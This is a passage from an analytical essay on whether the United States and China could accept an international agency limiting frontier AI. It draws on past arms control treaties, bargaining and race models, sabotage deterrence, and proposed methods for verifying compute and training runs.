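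Two weeks later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, added that one of the network's stations in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he called a probable explosion (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China denied any test and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own testing.

An international body declined to support an accusation by a government that provides a large part of its funding, which is a good sign for the independence of its technical staff. But the staff could not settle the matter. Only a visit to Lop Nur might have done so, and that requires a treaty that neither the United States nor China has ratified. Trump had already ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*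 (2026), Floyd wants the three countries to ratify together, which would at least mean that none of them has to go first.

### New START: the rivals inspect each other

New START took effect in February 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and to have up to 800 launchers in all, including those in reserve. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers.

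The United States and Russia both cared a great deal about their nuclear weapons, yet Russian officers let Americans into the bases. The two governments did this without an agency. They supplied and paid for the inspectors, and took disputes to a joint commission of their own officials. If Russia found a violation, it could complain or stop complying.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026), he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and wanted future talks to include France and Britain. Both countries then stopped exchanging data.

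The limits lasted longer than the inspections. Without inspections, the State Department had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. It found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Fear of an American build-up probably did as much as the treaty to keep Russia near the limit, since FAS calculates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every available warhead.

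New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year but never received a formal American answer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States objected partly because the treaty did not include China. DiNanno said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). The treaty's joint commission ended as well, and NTI, a Washington research group, expects its loss to encourage misunderstandings and worst-case planning.

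### China's record

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the OPCW has since inspected its chemical plants hundreds of times. This shows that Beijing can tolerate foreign inspectors on Chinese soil. It had good reasons to accept them in this case, since it declared old production facilities but no current stockpile, and the convention obliges Japan to destroy the very large number of chemical shells its army left in China in 1945.

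China has refused any limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. American officials estimate that its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600, and Yeaw claims that it could match the American arsenal within four or five years. Trump's first administration tried and failed to bring China into nuclear talks in 2020. After New START expired, the Chinese disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. According to Yeaw's account in the Los Angeles Times, China has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those that the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada.

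Gromyko took much the same position in 1946, when the Soviet Union was the weaker side. He argued that the stronger side should disarm first, and that the weaker side should not have to reveal much before then. If Beijing applied this argument to AI, it would ask the United States to give up some of its lead in compute before China accepted a limit.

Even talks between the two countries have been fragile. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and tighter trade restrictions. The AI talks, which trade negotiators now handle, could be suspended too.

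Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three nuclear powers of similar strength. It thinks agreements about AI in nuclear forces have a better chance, partly because China is a leader in AI and already wants to discuss the technology's risks. That may be right, but such agreements, like the promise made in Lima, would not restrict AI development.

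### Did they still want what they gave up?

| Case | What it limited | Who inspected | Who paid | What sponsors exempted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Nobody | No common budget | Numbers of cruisers | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic activity | An international owner | Nobody, as it never began | American bombs, until the last stage | Soviet abstention in December 1946 |
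| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | All chemical weapons | OPCW | Members, with a fifth from the US | The US president may refuse an inspection | In force, but short of money |
| Test-ban organisation, 1996 | Nuclear explosions | Monitoring stations, with no site visits yet | Members, including the US and China | Both avoid site visits by not ratifying | Treaty not in force |
| New START, 2011 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | The two parties | The two parties | Stored warheads and shorter-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

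Chemical weapons were the easiest to give up. Erath mentions a general view that they have little military use. In 1985, eight years before the convention was ready to sign, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stock. Congress still wanted newer chemical weapons to replace it, and Soviet chemists were still developing the Novichok nerve agents. But both countries had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack, and their old shells were leaking and expensive to guard.

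Nuclear testing is a similar case for the United States, which has carried out more than 1,000 tests and can check its warheads with computer simulations. China has carried out about 45 and has more to learn from another test, so a ban restricts China more.

Governments have also limited weapons they still wanted, such as battleships and long-range missiles. In 1922 admirals measured sea power in battleships, and Washington and Moscow still depend on their missiles. The governments accepted limits because each could keep what it thought it needed and hold its rival to the same number or fewer. They did not let an outside agency enforce either set of limits.

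Great powers have let international inspectors in when they were ready to give up a weapon, and have done the checking themselves when they were not. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a weapon had lost its value. Frontier AI is clearly like battleships and missiles, which the powers were not ready to give up, so the United States and China are more likely to agree on a cap they police themselves than to obey an agency that can order a halt.

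Even a ceiling would be harder to accept on AI than on warheads. A country with 1,550 deployed warheads can destroy any enemy, and another hundred add very little. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons stop gaining strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that AI has no obvious point at which this happens. A government that agreed to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP could not be confident that this was enough.

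## Would either power accept limits while it believes it is ahead?

A government that believes it is ahead in AI would probably reject an agency that treats both countries equally, unless it also thought that racing carried a large risk of catastrophe. It might well accept an agency that let it keep most of its lead. But the two governments would first have to agree on how big the lead is, and the one behind would have to trust the leader not to use its strength to rewrite the terms later.

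### What each side would give up

Suppose Washington puts the chance that American companies win the race at 80%. An agency that shared the benefits of AI equally would replace that chance with half the prize. Washington might also expect better terms next year, when it could negotiate from further ahead. Trump reasoned in much this way in September when he said a leader does not open its technology to the other side.

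Beijing has a different complaint. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to both countries, but American companies would start with more chips and better models, so Chinese companies might stay behind for as long as the cap lasted. China already rejects nuclear limits on similar grounds.

Better terms could ease either worry, but they help much less if both governments expect to win, since each then thinks it would do better with no deal.

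Critics of a pause often start from this rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. (Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than the Trump administration does, for AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.) The warning is about the United States stopping alone, which an agency would not require. But the warning would apply again if Washington doubted that China was complying.

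### Why a bargain can fail when both sides would gain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both with more. In his example, two states can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. With even odds, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

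Two states can still reach a deal when one is ahead. Suppose they dispute $100 and fighting would cost each of them $20. If one has an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other, so both would prefer a split of $70 to $30. A deal becomes impossible when both are too confident. If each is certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Fearon calls this mutual optimism, an idea he takes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey. It is present when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%.

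In 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were almost sure they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and after Russia refused, Japan attacked. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge to persuade Russia in the negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how the army planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

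An AI laboratory with a better training method has the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by showing the method to its rival, which would then copy it.

Fearon adds that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war. If they keep disagreeing, they have secrets from each other or they handle a complicated question differently. Both causes probably apply to AI, because companies hold unreleased models and experts draw different conclusions from the same published test scores. Hard bargaining doesn't seem to correct overconfidence either. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government facing a stubborn opponent in a crisis concluded that its chances were worse than it had thought.

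His other explanation is the commitment problem. The two sides agree about the odds and would both gain from a deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop it from doing so. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but its rival cannot hold it to that promise. The rival may prefer to fight while it still can because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

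Concessions can make the problem worse. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A concession in AI, such as access to a powerful model, could also strengthen the side that receives it.

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep each other honest, because a cheat loses the benefits of later cooperation. Fearon describes two gunslingers for whom this fails. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war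 before any state has built it. The gunslinger comparison depends on the first superintelligence being decisive. If it gave its owner only a modest advantage, the other country could still punish cheating.

Supremacy in AI may also look like something two states cannot share. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over apparently indivisible things are really commitment problems, which seems right for AI. Washington could promise China a fixed share of whatever American AI earns, but Beijing would have difficulty believing that the payments would continue.

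### A narrow lead leaves less room for caution

Fearon's theory is about bargains and explains little about what happens in a race without one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival.

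Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and can then expect about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will leave the leader alone as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, which is the highest level that still keeps it ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

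Knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually raises the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity, and capabilities that vary over the same range as safety, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and a two-thirds chance when both teams know both capabilities. In Fearon's theory, Washington and Beijing may need to agree who is ahead before they can strike a bargain. But if they agreed on that and not on terms, the race could become more dangerous than before.

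### When an agency beats a race

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a government's confidence affects its choice. Winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe subtracts 100 from each side's payoff. The agency removes the risk of catastrophe and gives each side half the prize, or 50. Inspections and lost secrecy subtract 6, which leaves each side with 44.

If a government thinks it has a chance p of winning, and that racing brings a chance c of catastrophe, racing is worth

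(1 − c) × 100p − 100c

This is less than 44 when c is greater than (p − 0.44)/(1 + p).

| Government's estimate of its chance of winning | Value of racing if there were no risk | Risk above which it prefers the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 4% |
| 60% | 60 | 10% |
| 80% | 80 | 20% |

For a government that gives itself a 60% chance, for example, a 10% risk makes racing worth 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44, the same as the agency. A government that gives itself only a 20% chance would accept an equal agency even if racing carried no risk, so only the leader is an obstacle to agreement.

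Nobody knows c, the risk that racing ends in catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a race to superintelligence. They cite surveys in which typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, though 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. A risk of 15% would persuade a government to accept limits if it put its chance of winning at 60%, but not at 80%. A risk of 5% would persuade only a government that thought the race was about even.

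These surveys probably overstate c. An agency would slow AI down without making it perfectly safe, so c should include only the extra risk from racing. The relevant estimate is also the president's, which may be far lower than the researchers'.

### Letting the leader keep most of its lead

The leader objects to equal shares, so the obvious answer is to make them unequal. Suppose both governments agree that the odds are 80 to 20 and that the risk of catastrophe is 4%. Racing is then worth 72.8 to the leader and 15.2 to the follower. Each side also loses 6 under the agency, so the leader needs 78.8 of the prize and the follower needs 21.2 to do as well as they would by racing. Those shares add up to exactly 100, so a division of about 79 to 21 is just enough for both. At any higher risk, both would prefer a range of divisions to racing.

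If the two sides agree on the odds, the size of the lead doesn't change this threshold. Their chances of winning add up to 100% whether the odds are 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. Racing is therefore worth 100 − 300c to them jointly, where c is the chance of a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and costs each side another 100. The agency is worth 88 jointly, so it is worth more than racing whenever c is above 4%.

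Disagreement about the odds raises the threshold quickly. If both governments rate their own chances at 60%, they jointly value racing at 120 − 320c, and no division satisfies both unless the risk is at least 10%. The result is the same if Washington rates its chances at 80% and Beijing rates its own at 40%. In that case, Beijing admits it is behind but thinks the gap is much smaller than Washington does. If Beijing instead rated its chances at 60%, the risk would have to exceed 15%.

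An unequal deal could set a higher cap for American companies, much as the 1922 naval treaty allowed the United States more battleships than Japan. Beijing would find 21% hard to defend at home even if the calculation behind it was fair.

Both governments would also have a reason to understate their fears about AI. If China privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, it would settle for as little as 14 instead of 21. Chinese and American negotiators would therefore do better to sound relaxed about the danger, but each side's calm would make an agreement look less urgent to the other.

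The more serious problem comes after the deal is signed, because the odds keep changing. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models keep improving under a cap on training compute, through better data and algorithms. Suppose two years into the 79–21 deal the American lead has grown, and both sides now put the odds at 95 to 5 in America's favor. With the risk still at 4%, China would accept as little as 7 to avoid a renewed race, so Washington could take most of China's share by threatening to leave. If China had caught up instead, it could demand 50. Each government can see this in advance, and the one that expects to lose ground may prefer to race now.

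Finke's recommended exit terms would not remove this threat. He suggests that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. He also assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a weak restraint on a state that thinks it could win outright.

### How far ahead is the United States?

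American companies have built every model that has led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Finke bases his assumption of about seven months on Epoch's work, so it is not an independent estimate. His figure is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues guessed a Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone.

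Other measures make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but the four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States.

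The argument resumed in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, in Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on only 12. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably make K3 look better than it is.

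The United States has a far bigger advantage in compute, partly because of its chip export controls. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

An American official could reasonably look at the spending and conclude that the lead will grow. A Chinese official could just as reasonably look at the 2.7% and at K3, which Moonshot built with far fewer chips than its American rivals have, and conclude that the lead will soon disappear. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This is an American's reading of Chinese thinking, and Chinese leaders may privately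 rate their chances quite differently.

A lead measured in months also does not translate directly into a chance of winning, so the two governments could agree on every benchmark and still disagree about p. Seven months could be decisive if superintelligence were a year away and made its first owner dominant within weeks. If progress is gradual and continues for decades, a seven-month lead may matter about as much as being first with a new jet engine.

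### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. A state has reason to race only if the first to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But a rival would then have reason to attack any project that could cancel its nuclear deterrent. A system able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

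They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Read in the order their text requires, their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

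which means that q has to be only a little above 11%.

With payoffs like these, neither side would seem to have much reason to race. Fearon makes a similar objection to explanations of war that rest on this kind of game. He finds it far-fetched that two states whose only problem was coordination would fail to solve it, since they could talk. Washington and Beijing do talk, and neither has offered to hold back. The more likely explanation is that at least one of them thinks winning is worth much more than 2.

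Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, and this is roughly what Katzke and Futerman propose. Their argument for cooperation therefore depends on verification working as well as on the dangers of the race.

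They also don't say how likely a loss of control is, only that it is more likely and more harmful if superintelligence would be decisive. In the worked model, this raises c but doesn't show that c passes 10% or 20%. Their argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. A government that just wants its companies to stay ahead, which they describe as the dominant view in American politics, can accept the whole argument and still pursue that goal.

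Katzke and Futerman note that a state could race without much risk of war if its rival also believed it could win, which may be another reason both governments find the race tolerable for now. China, as McGuire describes it, is such a rival. Its optimism makes a deal difficult but may also give Beijing a reason not to attack American data centres. The drawback is a close race, which is where Armstrong and colleagues find the least room for caution.

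Roussel and colleagues find, more surprisingly, that a leader can have more reason to stop than a follower. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and winning the race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, they say, theirs lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the benefit of winning. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

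When the two states are level and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas (at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty it plots) make a joint pause stable only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Below that ratio, both race. A leader with a 90% chance of winning will pause even while the follower races, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as winning would be good. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 67% but avoids the risk from its own haste. The follower keeps racing until a catastrophe would be about 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good.

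This seems to contradict the worked model, where a confident leader is harder to persuade, but the limits have different effects. A leader that pauses in the model by Roussel and colleagues keeps most of its advantage, whereas an agency with equal shares takes it away. American leaders could therefore readily accept slower and safer development while rejecting anything that helped China catch up. China would then be the one reluctant to slow down.

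Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear of losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, such as the open letters by AI researchers, the Bletchley summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. It shows growing concern among researchers and the public but provides little evidence about the views of the two presidents who would have to sign an agreement.

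### Threatening to sabotage the leader

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

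If they are right, a lead is worth less than it appears, because the follower can stop the leader from using it. Suppose the leader in the worked model has an 80% chance of winning, but sabotage would ruin its success 45% of the time. Racing is then worth 80 × 0.55 = 44 even with no risk of catastrophe, the same as an equal share in the agency. More reliable sabotage would make the leader prefer the agency.

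Deterrence would also help with the commitment problem, because a state could punish a broken promise without a court. Roussel and colleagues list the paper among proposals that might move both countries towards a joint pause.

But the threat works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. A bid for dominance might look like an ordinary training run with a better algorithm, which would make it harder to recognise than missiles in flight. The leading power may also believe it can protect its data centres while its rival believes it can destroy them, which is another case of mutual optimism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that the scheme needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

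Sabotage could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war, and a Chinese attack on an American data centre during such a crisis would be hard to contain. The threat of sabotage may persuade a leader to negotiate, but relying on it in place of an agreement is dangerous.

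### Could China threaten its way to inspecting the leader?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which the leading country accepts limits under a threat of open war. In early 2026, an American company working with the government builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build a far more capable one very quickly, and threatens war if development continues.

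The two governments make a mostly one-sided agreement to avoid a possible nuclear war. China checks that American AI is advancing slowly, and few inspections take place in China because it has so little compute. The United States might also give China its previous generation of models, or a share of its economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not their main forecast. Early 2026 passed without such a system or a known Chinese threat of this kind. Still, the story matches Fearon's account of preventive war fairly well. China would be fighting to avoid terms it would have to accept later, and Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength if that prevents an attack.

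In the worked model, a risk of war affects Washington's decision much as a risk of catastrophe does. If Washington sees a 5% chance of a technical catastrophe and a 16% chance that China attacks, and a war would be equally bad, the combined risk is about 20%. That is just enough to persuade a government that rates its chances at 80% to accept limits, even if the agency offers it only an equal share. An agreement that slowed the United States down but left it ahead would be even easier to accept.

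Washington might not believe China's threat to attack. If China has a 20% chance of winning the race and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, racing is still worth 14 to China, while it would lose 100 in a major war. The threat becomes credible only if Beijing expects to be at America's mercy after losing the race, or thinks it could keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons possible, because the attacker might judge that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

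Inspecting only American companies would also miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably brought into China. Chinese models are only months behind, so Washington would have good reason to fear that China would catch up while American companies stopped advancing under Chinese supervision. It would almost certainly demand inspections in China as well.

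## Can each side be checked without exposing its secrets?

The United States and China could probably let each other count their AI chips and visit their largest commercial data centres now without revealing much that matters. Checking what the chips are computing is harder, because inspectors would need either access to far more valuable secrets or devices that so far exist only as designs and small pilots.

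Arms control faced this problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors good enough to catch cheating would also see things an enemy could use. In their view, this helps explain why states keep building weapons when agreed limits would save both sides money. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

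### The argument in steps

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it.

1. The watched state will cheat unless the watcher is likely enough to catch it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
2. Sometimes satellites and spies can catch enough cheating on their own, and the two states can make a deal without inspectors.
3. Otherwise the watched state has to open its sites, where inspectors may also notice weak defences or other weapons.
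4. If inspectors learn too much, their government gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. It might attack, or build up its own forces. The watched state foresees this and refuses the inspections, so a deal also has to meet a security requirement.

Some invented numbers show how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 6 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. If d is the chance that they do, cheating doesn't pay when

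4d > 6(1 − d)

so d must be above 60%. Suppose the deal is worth 7 to the inspecting state, while betraying it to exploit what the inspectors saw is worth 10d, since better inspections reveal more. That state keeps the deal only if d is below 70%. Inspections with a 60% to 70% chance of catching a cheat therefore suit both sides. If the same inspections gave away twice as much, betrayal would be worth 20d and d would have to stay below 35%, so no level of inspection would work.

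In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal survives when the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

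### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

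Between the world wars, governments agreed to limits on battleships, which spies could check, but not to limits on armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have needed intrusive inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want France to find out that some of its military stocks were dangerously low.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. Its negotiators later proposed close inspection of a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type but reveal no technical details of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their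 generals objected to inspectors more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and secrecy was rarely the only obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and expresses doubt that today's nuclear rivals are. Vaynman argues in a later book, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. Better inspection methods would remove one obstacle to an AI agency without making either president want the agency.

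AI chips are more like aircraft factories than battleships, because the same chips can run a customer service chatbot or help plan a military operation. But most large AI data centres belong to companies, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to expose fewer military secrets.

### What an inspector might learn

A reasonable ranking, from least to most sensitive, is:

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Sensitivity |
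|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Estimate how large a model the country can train | Low, except for smuggled and military chips |
| Site locations | Plan sabotage or an air strike | Low for big commercial sites, high for military ones |
| Training methods | Copy them and catch up | High |
| Model parameters | Run the model, or study it for weaknesses | Very high, unless the developer publishes them |
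| Military uses | Learn about targets, plans and intelligence sources | Highest |

The two governments would differ somewhat on which secrets are most sensitive. A full chip count would be awkward for Beijing because it would show how many chips smugglers had brought in, and Washington could use the serial numbers to trace the suppliers. American companies are ahead, so Washington has more to lose if their training methods leak. Inspectors would learn nothing new from the parameters of most DeepSeek models, which are already public.

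Training methods may also be the easiest secret for a person to carry out of the building. An engineer could remember a useful trick after seeing one page of notes, but couldn't memorise a file of several hundred gigabytes.

### Checks that governments could use now

A chip register would start with the factories that make advanced chips. Governments would declare where the chips went, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that they stayed there. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately. Governments would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Inspectors would learn how many chips there are and where they are, which for military chips could amount to a list of targets.

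Satellites and outside estimates of power use reveal less, and neither government needs permission to use them. They can show that Horinger has a new building and roughly how much electricity it could use, but they can't reliably show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that outside observation alone cannot verify compliance with rules on AI development.

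Inspectors inside a data centre can check the equipment and look for undeclared machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets.

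Inspectors could learn even less if they checked the wiring instead of the software, because they would never have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

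Interviews and whistleblower channels are also ready to use, and they can expose undeclared projects. Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are less sure in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their caution seems wiser for two governments that treat leaks to each other as espionage. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to Americans would risk a very long prison sentence. Interviews are also hard to limit to questions of compliance, since the people who know whether a run was legal usually know how it worked.

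### Devices that answer one question

An AI version of the 1987 missile sensor would confirm that a data centre had followed the rules and reveal nothing else. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work. For a Chinese training run, the steps would be:

1. A device in the Chinese data centre turns the data, code and model parameters into short strings of characters. The strings do not reveal the originals, but they make it practically impossible to substitute something else later. Cryptographers call them commitments.
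2. The American side receives the strings, while the Chinese operator keeps the data.
3. The operator later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have helped to build and secure.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the strings, and test whether the run followed the rules.
5. Both governments receive the result, but neither sees the other's data.

If the computers gave an unclear answer, human assessors could study the material inside the neutral data centre and report only yes or no. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessors might signal the answer with a flag visible from outside. Their memories could not be wiped like a computer's, so the assessors might then have to stay out of AI jobs for years.

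Some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have security features that could produce the commitments. But nobody can check the whole structure of such a chip without destroying it, so each government might suspect a hidden function in the other country's chips, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's. Separate devices attached to the network could use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine.

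Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy such separate devices in as little as several months of focused work. Building new features into AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and then replace much of the existing stock. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of secure processor, which sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, would take less than two years to design and test. Owners could then add it to chips they already have.

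Harack and colleagues judge that no complete system could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that a few years of serious effort could produce one. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful but warn that cheats will probably be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

Engineers had begun testing parts of these systems by 2026:

- Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It records network traffic so that another computer can repeat some of the work and compare the results.
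- The same article says that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing devices on racks of H100s against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. The team will publish its failures as well as its successes.
- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an H200 to check what the chip is doing. The recordings include training hidden inside a workload that the operator declared as serving users.
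- *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whether a meter for a whole site, taking 20 readings a second, could reveal undeclared training.
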